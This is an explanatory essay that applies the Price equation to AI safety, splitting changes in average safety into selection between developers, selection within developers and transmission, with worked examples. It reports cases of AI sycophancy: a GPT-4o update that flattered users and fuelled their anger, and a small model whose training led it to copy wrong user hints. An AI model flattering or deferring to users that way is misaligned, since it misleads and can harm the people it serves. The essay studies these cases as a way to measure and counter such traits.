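# The Price equation applied to AI safety practices: selection within and between developers

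## What the Price equation measures, and how it applies to AI developers

The Price equation is an accounting rule from evolutionary biology. It splits the change in a population's average trait into a part that comes from some members growing faster than others and a part that comes from the members themselves changing. George Price published it in the early 1970s, and researchers have since applied it outside biology, most recently to AI.

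We can use the Price equation to examine whether the AI that people use could become safer on average while every developer (a company or laboratory that trains AI models) becomes less safe, and whether the reverse could happen.

The average safety of AI use can rise while every developer becomes less safe, and it can fall while every developer improves. Suppose two developers split the market evenly, and an auditor scores one developer's safety at 8 out of 10 on average and the other's at 4. The average across all use is 6. Over the next year both scores drop by half a point, but the safer developer grows to 80% of the market. The new average is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 3.5, or 6.7. If instead both scores rise by half a point and the less safe developer grows to 80% of the market, the average falls to 5.3.

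Statisticians call this effect Simpson's paradox. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes a microbial version, in which a strain's share falls within every group but rises overall because the groups that start with more of it end up larger. Chuang et al. produced the effect in the laboratory (*Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, 2009).

### A worked example with three models

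This example uses invented numbers for three AI models. We measure use in millions of requests a day, and the safety score, z, runs from 0 to 10. The growth factor, w, is a model's use at the end of the year divided by its use at the start. Biologists call w fitness.

| Model | Use at start | Safety score (z) | Growth factor (w) | Use at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 8 | 1.0 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 5 | 2.0 | 60 |
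| C | 20 | 2 | 2.0 | 40 |

The average score, weighted by each model's use, fell by 0.7, from 5.9 to 5.2. No model changed. The average fell because use of B and C grew and use of A did not, and the equation counts this kind of shift as *selection*.

The equation expresses selection as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For each model, the calculation multiplies the difference between its growth and the average growth of 1.5 by the difference between its score and the average score. Model A grew 0.5 less than average and scored 2.1 above average, so its product is −1.05. The products for B and C are −0.45 and −1.95. The average of the three products, weighted by each model's starting use, is a covariance of −1.05. Dividing this by the average growth of 1.5 gives −0.7, which is exactly the change in the average score.

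Now let one model change as well. During the year B's developer tightens its safety testing, and B's score rises from 5 to 7. The average at year's end becomes 6.0, slightly above where it began. The Price equation accounts for both movements:

(mean w) × (change in mean z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × change in z)

The left side is the change in the average score multiplied by average growth. The first term on the right, the covariance of growth with safety, is the selection part. The second term multiplies each model's change in score by that model's growth, since a revision matters more in a model that has gained users. The E means that these products are averaged over the models, again weighted by starting use. Biologists call this second part *transmission* because in their field it covers differences between parents and offspring. In the example, the left side is 1.5 × 0.1 and the right side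 is −1.05 + 1.2, so both equal 0.15.

Users moved away from the safest model, but average safety still rose because one developer improved one product. Use of the least safe model also doubled. Average safety can therefore rise while people use more unsafe AI, which matters if the harm someone fears comes from the worst model rather than the typical one.

Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average, and is the covariance of the quantity with itself. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, follows Price in writing the selection term as a slope times a variance. The slope is that of the best-fitting straight line relating growth to score. For the three models it is about −0.19, so each extra point of safety goes with a growth factor about 0.19 lower. The variance of the scores is 5.49, and the product is the same −1.05. Gardner stresses that the product is correct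 however badly the line fits, so the true relation between safety and growth need not be a straight line.

This split explains Price's own complaint about the equation. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he wrote to the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. The covariance alone combines the two, so if all models had nearly the same safety score, selection on safety would be close to zero even if customers cared a great deal about safety.

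### Price, Hamilton and selection between groups

Price left IBM at 44. *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995) recounts that he moved to the Galton Laboratories in London in 1967 with no professional experience in evolutionary genetics. His first paper on the subject, *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970), is two pages long. Two geneticists, Alan Robertson and C. C. Li, had already found the covariance part independently. Frank credits Price with the full equation, which the second term makes exact under all conditions.

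Even in that first paper, Price applied the equation beyond genes, using the example of students taking a course. If their chances of passing vary with IQ, and nobody's IQ changes during the course, the covariance term gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. If IQs do change, the calculation also needs the second term. Selection in this example happens through students dropping out, without any reproduction.

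A second paper, in 1972, extended the method to groups. The equation's second term measures how each member of a population changes, and a member may itself be a group. Applying the equation again inside each group separates selection between groups from selection within them. ProSocial World (2022) reproduces Hamilton's recollection of Price asking him, "Have you seen how my formula works for group selection?" Hamilton had not, and at the time he thought group selection too vague an idea to be worth keeping. He later adopted the method, and Discover's *Innate social aptitudes of man*, a commentary on his 1975 paper of the same name, describes how he used the equation in that paper to separate levels of selection. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, traces essentially all modern discussion of group selection to Price's 1972 paper and Hamilton's development of it.

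Some biologists think the equation is empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side, which is true but unhelpful. Gardner replies that the remark does help someone who does not yet know the aim of the game. On this view, the equation defines selection, and other models are needed to predict it. Both sides agree that the equation is an identity, true of any numbers put into it, so data about AI developers can only fill in its terms, not confirm or refute it.

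The equation also does not provide a forecast. Frank explains that one year's figures give next year's average but not next year's covariance, which is needed to calculate the average for the year after. Projecting further ahead requires extra assumptions about how growth depends on the trait.

### Models as units, developers as groups

The derivation doesn't require birth, death or heredity. Frank's 2012 article builds the equation from two sets of things and a rule linking members of one to members of the other. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* notes that fitness can mean the number of offspring or cultural descendants, or just an individual's ability to persist, such as a worker's ability to stay employed in a trade. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies the equation to online communities.

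Gardner lists four things that anyone who speaks of selection has to specify: the units, the population they belong to, the trait, and the measure of success. For AI developers, the unit can be a deployed model, weighted by how much people use it, and the population can be all deployed models from the developers being compared, grouped by developer. The trait can be a score for one safety practice or property, such as the share of a fixed list of pre-release tests that a model went through. Success can be measured as growth in use.

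*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that developers, consumers and regulators all influence which models end up in use, banned or copied, and compares their choices to the forces that determine whether an organism survives. A model may gain users because it is cheap or because it comes preinstalled on a phone. The covariance term in the Price equation measures any association between growth and safety, whatever its cause.

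Other researchers have applied the equation to AI using different units. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers programs that design their own successors and defines fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to each program's descendants. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) apply the equation to the training of a single model. Their units are pairs of a prompt and a response, and fitness is the factor by which a training step changes a pair's probability. They trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with hints, some of them wrong, and rewarded only correct answers. The covariance they calculated closely tracked the measured change in the model's tendency to follow wrong hints. This is good evidence that researchers can estimate the selection term for an AI system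 in practice, at least under laboratory conditions where they can compute every fitness directly.

Their experiment also had no transmission term, because a given response is equally sycophantic whichever version of the model produced it. Deployed models can have one, because a developer can change a model's filters or usage rules while people are using it. Whether a change counts as selection or transmission then depends partly on how the analyst defines the units. If the analyst treats a product and its stricter update as one unit, the improvement is transmission. If the two versions run side by side and the analyst counts them separately, the movement of users from the old one to the new one is selection. This choice affects the split between the two terms but not the total change, so anyone comparing two estimates has to check that they use the same units.

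*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) is the nearest precedent for treating firms as groups. It gives a multilevel Price equation for organisations that employ both people and AI agents, but the equation tracks performance, not safety. No one appears to have published an estimate of how safety and growth vary together within and between AI developers.

### Whether safety is costly

For the Price equation, a safety practice is *costly* if it lowers a model's growth relative to the same developer's other models. A safety practice need not be costly in this sense. Extra months of testing may delay a launch and lose customers to a quicker product, but they may also catch faults that would have driven customers away.

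Models of AI races usually assume that safety puts a developer at a disadvantage. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses to compare language models with people, two companies choose Safe or Unsafe in each round. Safe moves a company forward by 1.0 and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns a higher immediate payoff whatever the rival does, with 2.4 against 1.0 if the rival plays Safe and 2.0 against 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe. Because the disadvantage is written into the rules, such a game can show how players respond to it, but not whether real developers face one or how large it is.

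*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can push developers towards earlier deployment and less evaluation, but adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. The sign of the covariance between a safety practice and growth among a developer's models therefore has to be measured. Even a negative covariance would not prove that the practice slowed growth, since the safer models might also differ from the rest in price or age.

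### The hypothesis and its alternatives

The hypothesis is that selection works against safety practices within developers but favours them between developers. Usage within each company shifts towards the models with less of the practice, while companies with more of it grow faster than others in the industry. Wilson and Wilson find the same idea in Darwin's *Descent of Man*, where high moral standards give an individual little or no advantage over others in the tribe but help the tribe against its rivals.

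*Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* gives a set of rules under which this happens. Each cooperator leaves one offspring and helps every other member of its group to have one more. Each cheater leaves two offspring and helps nobody. Under these rules, a group of ten that starts with eight cooperators grows to 84 members, and its share of cooperators falls from 80% to 76%. A group of ten that starts with two cooperators grows to only 36, and its share falls from 20% to 11%. Although the cooperators' share falls in each group, it rises from 50% to 57% in the two groups combined.

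A microbial cooperator's help goes directly to the rest of its group, a mechanism that AI developers may lack. A safety practice would work the same way only if one model's good record brought customers to the developer's other models, for instance through reputation. Without such spillover, safer developers might still grow faster, but for reasons unrelated to their safety.

Selection may also lower average safety at both levels, in which case only changes to the models themselves can keep the average from falling. If selection instead raises it at both levels, the practice is not costly in the sense above, and the feared conflict between safety and growth does not arise, at least over the period measured.

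The last combination is a gain within developers and a loss between them. Each company's customers move towards its safer models, while the companies with lower scores outgrow the rest. If no model changes and the loss is larger than the gain, the average score falls. Every developer could then truthfully report progress on safety even though the AI in use had become less safe on average.

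## How the equation separates change within developers from change between them

Telling these combinations apart takes the multilevel form from Price's 1972 paper, which we can derive from the simple equation above.

### Deriving the three terms

Start by treating each developer as if it were a single unit. Its safety score, Z, is the average score of its models, weighted by their use at the start of the year. Its growth factor, W, is its total use at the end of the year divided by its total use at the start. The simple equation then reads:

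(mean W) × (change in mean Z) = Cov(W, Z) + E(W × change in Z)

The covariance picks up users moving towards safer or less safe developers. The last term collects the changes in each developer's own average, and such an average can change for two reasons. Users may shift from one of the developer's models to another, or the models themselves may change. To separate these, we apply the simple equation again, this time to the models of one developer:

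W × (change in Z) = Cov within the developer(w, z) + E within the developer(w × change in z)

The left side here is the same product that the previous equation averages in its last term. Putting the right side in its place gives the multilevel form:

(mean w) × (change in mean z) = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov within each developer(w, z)] + E(w × change in z)

Mean W has become mean w because, with the right weights, averaging over developers and averaging over all their models give the same number.

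The first term on the right, the *between-developer term*, is positive when safer developers grow faster than less safe ones. The second, the *within-developer term*, is positive when safer models tend to outgrow the other models of the same developer. The last, the *transmission term*, covers changes to the models themselves.

Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, derives the same two selection terms by starting from the selection term of the simple equation, Cov(w, z), and splitting it. A model's growth equals its developer's average growth plus its own departure from that average, or w = W + (w − W). The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so Cov(w, z) across all models equals Cov(W, z), the between-developer term, plus Cov(w − W, z), the within-developer term.

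How that total divides within and between developers depends on who owns which model. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, the covariance of growth with safety was −1.05. If one developer makes A and another makes both B and C, the whole −1.05 falls between developers, because B and C grew at the same rate. If instead one developer makes A and B and another makes C, with the same models and users, about −0.49 falls between developers and −0.56 within them. Lehtonen warns that even an arbitrary division of a population into groups can produce a between-group term, so the term is meaningful only if the groups are. Developers are at least minimally meaningful groups, since each one sets its own budgets and decides what to release.

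As Frank notes, the substitution also works at further levels, so an analyst with enough data could split a developer into product lines, a product line into models, and a model into versions.

### Why the weights are starting sizes

The average safety of all AI use is the sum of each developer's average safety multiplied by its share of use. *The Price Equation* (2015) uses this formula for the average of any divided set. Here, the shares are those at the start of the year. The growth factors then convert starting use into final use, so weighting developers by final use would count their growth twice.

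Equal weights also give the wrong result unless the developers start with equal shares of use. Suppose one developer has 90% of use, scores 8 and doesn't grow, while another has 10%, scores 4 and triples its use. Nothing changes within either developer, but the average score falls from 7.6 to 7.0. With starting shares as weights, the covariance is −0.72 and mean growth is 1.2, which gives the correct fall of 0.6. With equal weights, the covariance is −2 and mean growth is 2, which gives a fall of 1.0. That would be correct if the two developers had started with equal shares.

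The same rule applies when averaging the within-developer covariances, so a shift among the models of a company with 90% of use counts nine times as much as an equal shift in a company with 10%.

Clarke (2014), in *Multi-Level Selection and the Explanatory Value of Mathematical Decompositions*, points out that the covariance between groups is strictly a sum over individuals, even though its formula seems to involve only groups. An analyst can therefore calculate it by listing every model with its developer's W and Z, then taking the covariance over the list, weighting each model by its starting use. Developers with the same total starting use then get the same weight, however many models they have.

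### Two developers and a costly practice

In the next example, with invented numbers, the two selection terms have opposite signs. Developers A and B each start with 100 units of use, where a unit is, say, a million requests a day. A unit is safe (z = 1) if the model serving it has a certain safety practice, and unsafe (z = 0) if not. At A, 80% of units are safe, and at B, 20%. Each unit grows according to this rule:

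w = 1 + 0.6Z − 0.1z

A safe unit grows by 0.1 less than an unsafe unit at the same developer. But every unit, safe or not, grows more when a larger share of its developer's units are safe, as might happen if safety improves the company's reputation.

| Developer | Type of unit | Use at start | Growth factor (w) | Use at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | 80 | 1.38 | 110.4 |
| A | Unsafe | 20 | 1.48 | 29.6 |
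| B | Safe | 20 | 1.02 | 20.4 |
| B | Unsafe | 80 | 1.12 | 89.6 |

A grows from 100 to 140, and its safe share falls from 80% to 78.9%. B grows from 100 to 110, and its safe share falls from 20% to 18.5%. Safe use across both developers is now 130.8 out of 250, so the total safe share rises from 50% to 52.3%.

For the between-developer term, A's growth of 1.40 is 0.15 above the mean of 1.25, and its safe share is 0.3 above the mean of 0.5. B is below both means by the same amounts. Multiplying the two deviations gives 0.045 for each developer, so the covariance is +0.045.

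We can calculate the within-developer term as slope times variance. Within each developer, growth falls by 0.1 when z goes from 0 to 1, and the variance of z is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so the covariance is −0.016 at both A and B. The safe share falls by 1.1 percentage points at A and 1.5 at B, but the equation multiplies each change by the developer's growth, and both products are −0.016.

No unit changed type, so the transmission term is zero. The total is 0.045 − 0.016, or 0.029. Dividing by the mean growth of 1.25 gives 0.023, which is the rise from 50% to 52.3%. Between-developer selection added 3.6 percentage points, and within-developer selection subtracted 1.3.

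This is Simpson's paradox again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* describes how treated patients can recover more often than untreated ones overall, even though treated patients of each sex recover less often than untreated patients of the same sex. This can happen if most treated patients belong to the sex that recovers more often anyway. In our example, the end of the year corresponds to treatment and the developers to the sexes. Final use looks safer because more of it is at A, where most units were safe all along.

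The paradox occurs only if the between-developer term is larger than the combined loss inside the developers. Here the term is 0.045 and the loss is 0.016. The term would be smaller if the two companies' safe shares were closer together.

Transmission can hide the effect of selection. Suppose that on the last day of the year, B adds the practice to a quarter of the use that began the year without it. That quarter was 20 of the original 200 units and has grown by a factor of 1.12, so the transmission term is 0.1 × 1.12, or 0.112. B's safe share now ends at 38.9% instead of 18.5%, and the total safe share ends at 61.3%. B can truthfully report a large improvement, but the within-developer term is still −0.016 because B's customers moved towards its unsafe models during the year.

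The practice's growth penalty affects both the within-developer and between-developer terms. If we delete the −0.1z from the rule, the within-developer term disappears. A then grows by a factor of 1.48 and B by 1.12, and the between-developer term rises from 0.045 to 0.054. It rises because the penalty had slowed A more than B, as A had more safe units. The total safe share would then reach 54.2%.

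According to Clarke, the within-group term measures the difference that would disappear if every member of a group grew at the group's average rate. In our example, all of A's units would grow by 1.40 and all of B's by 1.10, and the total safe share would reach 53.6%. Clarke argues that this hypothetical change is worth considering mainly when a group's members divide a common pool, so that one member's gain is another's loss. Chips that a developer divides among its models would be such a pool, but a good reputation would not, because one model can benefit from it without leaving less for the others.

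### The bacterial experiment

Chuang et al. recreated this arithmetic with two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. The producers make a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on resistance to an antibiotic. The other strain makes none but responds to it, so it benefits from living near producers without the burden of making the molecule.

The researchers mixed the strains in 12 proportions, from no producers to all producers. They let the cultures grow without the antibiotic, diluted them a hundredfold into a medium that contained it, and waited 12 to 13 hours. They did this 21 times. Non-producers grew faster than producers within each mixture. But cultures that started with a higher share of producers ended up larger, with a correlation of 0.988.

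To measure the overall change, the researchers combined equal volumes of the ten cultures that contained both strains. They did this in 19 of the 21 trials, and the producers' share of the combined population rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across trials. This rise matched what they had calculated from the growth of the separate cultures.

The experiment is strong evidence that a trait can become less common within groups and still become more common overall in a real population. It does not show whether AI developers meet the conditions for this, and the researchers found that those conditions are hard to meet.

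The paradox depended partly on timing. If the cultures grow until they run out of room, those with 20% and 80% producers end up at similar sizes, and the paradox disappears. A measurement of AI developers could also depend on the period it covers. Safer companies might lead while the market is expanding and lose that lead once everyone who wants AI has it.

The other condition was that the groups had to differ enough in composition. Chance alone could produce these differences. The researchers diluted an even mixture so heavily that each of 288 small wells started with only a few cells, which left some wells with mostly producers and others with hardly any. When the average number of founding cells was low enough, the producers' share rose in a single round. In another test, they started with 10% producers and ran five rounds, pooling all the wells after each round and spreading the cells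 thinly again. Producers ended at more than 95% of the population.

This long rise depended on the experimenters creating new differences between groups in every round by breaking up the groups and forming new ones at random. AI companies' models are not regrouped this way. In the two-developer example, if the growth rule stayed the same and neither company changed its models, the total safe share would climb to about 62% in the eighth year and then start to fall. By then, A would have 88% of all use, so outgrowing B could raise the total only a little more. A's own safe share would have dropped from 80% to 69% and would still be falling. A rise in the total safe share in one year is therefore weak evidence that a practice that slows a model's growth will last.

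*Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* makes a related criticism of how microbiologists explain cooperation. It objects that saying groups of cooperators do better than groups of selfish individuals overlooks the advantage that selfish individuals have inside each group. The claim that safety will spread because customers prefer safe companies has the same gap. Even if customers do prefer them, the practice may be becoming less common inside those companies.

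### Harré's equation for firms that use AI

The trait in Harré's multilevel equation is performance, such as a person's productivity or an AI system's accuracy. The groups can be departments, teams or whole firms. Fitness is the ability to last and gain influence. For a person, this could mean promotions, and for an AI system, how often the organisation deploys it.

Harré's first equation has a covariance between groups and an average covariance within groups, but no separate transmission term, so it is exact only if nobody's performance changes during the period. If a firm upgrades its only AI system and everything else stays the same, performance rises but both covariances are zero. This omission is especially serious for AI because, as Harré observes, organisations can modify AI systems far faster than people can improve their abilities.

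The second equation splits the within-group part into one covariance for people and one for AI agents, then adds two cross terms. One cross term is the covariance of people's fitness with the performance of the AI agents they work with. The other is the covariance of the AI agents' fitness with the people's performance.

We can test whether these terms add up to the real change with four agents in one firm, all with equal starting weight. One person and one AI agent are strong, each with a performance score of 6 and a growth factor of 1.5. The other person and AI agent are weak, each with a score of 4 and a growth factor of 0.5. The scores stay the same, but average performance rises from 5 to 5.5 because the strong agents gain influence. Since mean growth is 1, the terms should add up to this change of 0.5.

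With only one firm, there is no between-group term. The covariance among the people is 0.5, and so is the covariance among the AI agents. The cross terms depend on who works with whom:

| Working pairs | Human and AI terms | Cross terms | Total | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong with strong, weak with weak | 1.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Everyone equally with everyone | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
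| Strong with weak | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The total is wrong in all three cases. Part of the error comes from adding the human and AI covariances at full value, although each type makes up only half of the firm. If we more generously define the firm's performance as the human average plus the AI average, the real change would be 1.0, exactly the sum of the human and AI terms. The total would then be correct only in the middle row, where the cross terms are zero.

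The cross terms may still help describe how a firm matches people with AI systems, but they are not part of the change in performance. If working with a good AI agent helps someone win a promotion, that person's own growth factor already includes the benefit.

A correct version would treat people and AI agents as two subgroups of the firm and apply the simple equation once more. Each type's covariance would be weighted by its starting size. A covariance between the two types would replace the cross terms, and it would be positive if the type with the higher average performance gained influence relative to the other. In the four-agent example, this covariance is zero because the two types have the same averages, and the total is the correct 0.5.

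Harré's technical appendix also gives every group the same weight, which is valid only when the groups start at the same size. To apply the framework to AI developers, an analyst would need to replace performance with a safety score, weight groups by starting size, drop the cross terms and add the transmission term. The result is the three-term equation derived above.

Harré's suggestions for measuring the fitness of AI systems are easier to apply here. They include how much computing power an organisation gives a system, how often it updates the system, and how many new uses it finds for the system. Harré also notes that an organisation may limit its most capable systems because it worries about safety or control. A developer that did this with its own models would raise its within-developer term for safety, whatever its customers preferred.

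## Selection among models and projects inside a developer

A developer influences which of its models grow long before customers see them. It rewards some responses during training and not others, picks one candidate model for release, tries candidates out on a sample of users, and divides computing power and staff among projects. Customers then choose among the models on offer. Something different plays the part of fitness at each of these points:

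| Point of selection | Unit | Fitness | Selection works against safety when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | A response to a prompt | Growth in the response's probability | Unsafe responses earn more reward |
| Choice among candidates | A candidate model | Whether the candidate goes forward | Safer candidates do worse on the deciding tests |
| Tests on users | A candidate shown to some users | Its share of traffic after the test | Users prefer the less safe candidate |
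| Budgeting | A project or team | Growth in its computing power or staff | Safety projects grow more slowly than the rest |
| Customers' choice | A deployed model | Growth in use | Safer models are dearer, slower or less pleasant |

Only the last row uses deployed models, the default unit of the within-developer term. The other rows have units of their own, so an analyst can't add the five covariances. But the earlier choices determine which models customers can choose from and how safe those models are.

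### Reward during training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a scoring rule gives each response a reward, and a training step makes the highly rewarded responses more likely. Under Soubki and colleagues' definition of fitness, the average fitness of responses is 1 because probabilities sum to 1. The covariance of fitness with a trait therefore equals the change in the trait's average, without dividing by average fitness.

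Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives most other common learning algorithms from the same equation, including those that adjust a single set of parameters and have no population. Because the equation is an identity, an experiment on a language model can only test whether researchers can estimate its terms from a sample of responses.

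Soubki and colleagues wanted to estimate *hitchhiking*, in which a trait spreads because it occurs together with something else that is being selected. They cite the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also got floppy ears and spotted coats. They define a trait as hitchhiking if training makes it more or less common even though the reward doesn't explicitly target it.

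They first simulated this without a language model, using 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. Every response had a hidden quality that alone determined its chance of a reward, and some also had a trait that did not affect reward. Training spread the trait when it was more common among good responses and reduced it when it was more common among bad ones. If no response had the trait to begin with, training could not spread it because its variance was zero.

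In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered arithmetic questions with four options each and earned a reward only for correct answers. In five conditions, the questions came with a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no hints. Each condition had three training runs of 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight responses to each.

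A model that picks the same wrong answer as the user may be deferring to the user, or it may have made a mistake on its own. To separate the two, the study used two versions of each of 512 test questions, with a different wrong suggestion from the user in each. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it, minus how often it chose that answer when the user suggested the other one. It is 0 if suggestions make no difference and 1 if the model always copies them.

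Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. In the 10%, 25% and no-suggestion conditions, the measure stayed near zero. Averaged over the three runs, the Price equation estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

The gap between 25% and 50% probably arises because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Copying a suggestion that is right no more often than that gains nothing, but copying one that is right half the time doubles the reward of a model that can't do the sum. The reward rule was correct throughout, and the habit of copying spread because users in the training data were usually worth copying.

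A second experiment tracked 15 internal features of a larger, two-billion-parameter model as it trained on word problems. The estimates again matched the measured changes, with a correlation of 0.98. Features associated with correct answers before training mostly became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers mostly became weaker. This happened within the first three to five of 20 training steps, but accuracy kept improving afterwards. A developer that wants to catch an unwanted trait as it spreads would therefore have to look early, and the researchers recommend tracking such traits throughout training, not just at the end.

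The method can estimate a change only after it has happened, because calculating fitness requires the model from after the training step. In the second experiment, the researchers also froze the layers in which they measured the features, to keep the transmission term at zero. They concede that this may be impractical in real training. As a remedy, they suggest, but did not test, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response shows the unwanted trait. This only works for traits that someone has thought to measure.

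All of this selection is among the responses of one model, a level below selection among a developer's models. In the equation for models, a change that training makes to a model's own score belongs to the transmission term. The experiment is good evidence of how a model can pick up an unsafe habit, but it can't show whether models with that habit gain users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

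The best-documented case of selection among candidate models is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

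*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes what happened next, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some of ChatGPT's users. The clear winner was a version known inside the company as HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back the next day.

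The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. It prolonged conversations and praised the user too much. OpenAI released it anyway, finishing the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The two accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew. OpenAI writes that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some had only said the model felt slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had no test for it among its release checks and gave good results with users more weight than the testers' doubts. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built one in 2022.

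A release decision like this can change average safety a lot, because the released model gets all the traffic. Suppose four candidates each serve the same number of test users and have safety scores of 7, 7, 6 and 4, for an average of 6. Releasing the last one to everybody lowers the average by 2 points, while releasing one of the first two raises it by 1. The change is the released model's score minus the candidates' average, so it can only be large if the candidates differ a lot. OpenAI's safety evaluations had already removed the candidates that scored badly on what the company measured, but nothing had narrowed the differences in sycophancy.

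No one has published sycophancy scores for the candidates, so we can't calculate the real covariance. HH was clearly more sycophantic than the version it replaced, but we don't know whether it was more sycophantic than the candidates it beat. If all the candidates were equally sycophantic, the user tests didn't select for sycophancy, and the added reward signal caused the whole increase.

The result also depends on which dates are compared. On April 23 and again on April 30, ChatGPT's users had the older version of GPT-4o. Comparing only those two days would show no selection, although hundreds of millions of people used a less safe model in between.

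Under Soubki and colleagues' definition, this was hitchhiking, since OpenAI never set out to reward flattery. But users seem to have liked the flattery itself, in which case it didn't need to be tied to another trait to be selected. GG, the older version OpenAI went back to, is a clearer example. It was also too sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged when he wrote that the last couple of updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because an earlier version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. GG's sycophancy survived because it came in the same model as those skills.

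If a bad trait is only hitchhiking on useful skills, a developer can look for a model that has the skills without the trait, and users will be just as happy. If users like the trait itself, the safer model will keep losing user tests, and the company will have to overrule the results to choose it.

### Cases in which the safer model won

OpenAI eventually overruled its user tests by withdrawing HH. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, block future releases even when user tests look good. Such a veto sets a failing candidate's fitness to zero, however much users like it. Like a penalty in training, it can only stop behaviour that testers notice.

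In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. If we count the two models as separate units, the switch was selection in favour of safety. The amount of selection was probably large, since a new default reaches everyone who doesn't seek out the old one.

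A developer usually replaces its default model to offer better abilities or to save money. A safety improvement in the new model spreads along with those changes, an effect known as hitchhiking. GPT-5, for example, may have replaced earlier models for reasons other than being safer.

Some users disliked the change and said GPT-5 was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. By then OpenAI had also started to let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "candid". This gives customers' preferences more weight. If the settings differ in safety and an analyst counts each setting as a unit, customers can raise or lower average safety without changing models.

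The pull from customers may be stronger if we measure growth in messages or hours instead of people, because heavy users then count for more. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harms people, because those who are already struggling may talk to a chatbot more. Still, a version that attracts more use isn't necessarily serving its users better.

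### Computing power and staff

Inside a developer, projects compete for chips and people. The unit of selection is a project or team, its size is its computing power or headcount, and its fitness is how much that size grows over the year. Safety's share of these resources falls if safety projects grow more slowly than the company's other work.

The most widely reported case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than their supervisors. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received this share and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's actual share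 at 1–2%.

According to Quartz, one person said that OpenAI had never settled whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year for four years. Even 5% is more than twice what the team reportedly received.

Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024. In a post that Fortune (2024) quoted, he described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership about "the company's core priorities." The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had announced his departure days earlier. OpenAI disbanded the team after the two resignations.

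This is good evidence that OpenAI gave safety research less than it had promised. The within-developer covariance instead measures whether the team grew more slowly than the rest of the company. If a safety team goes from 1 unit of computing power to 3 while the whole company goes from 100 to 200, the team's share rises from 1% to 1.5%, so selection favours it, even if the company had promised it 20 units. To find the sign of the covariance for Superalignment, we would need its computing power and the company's total at two dates.

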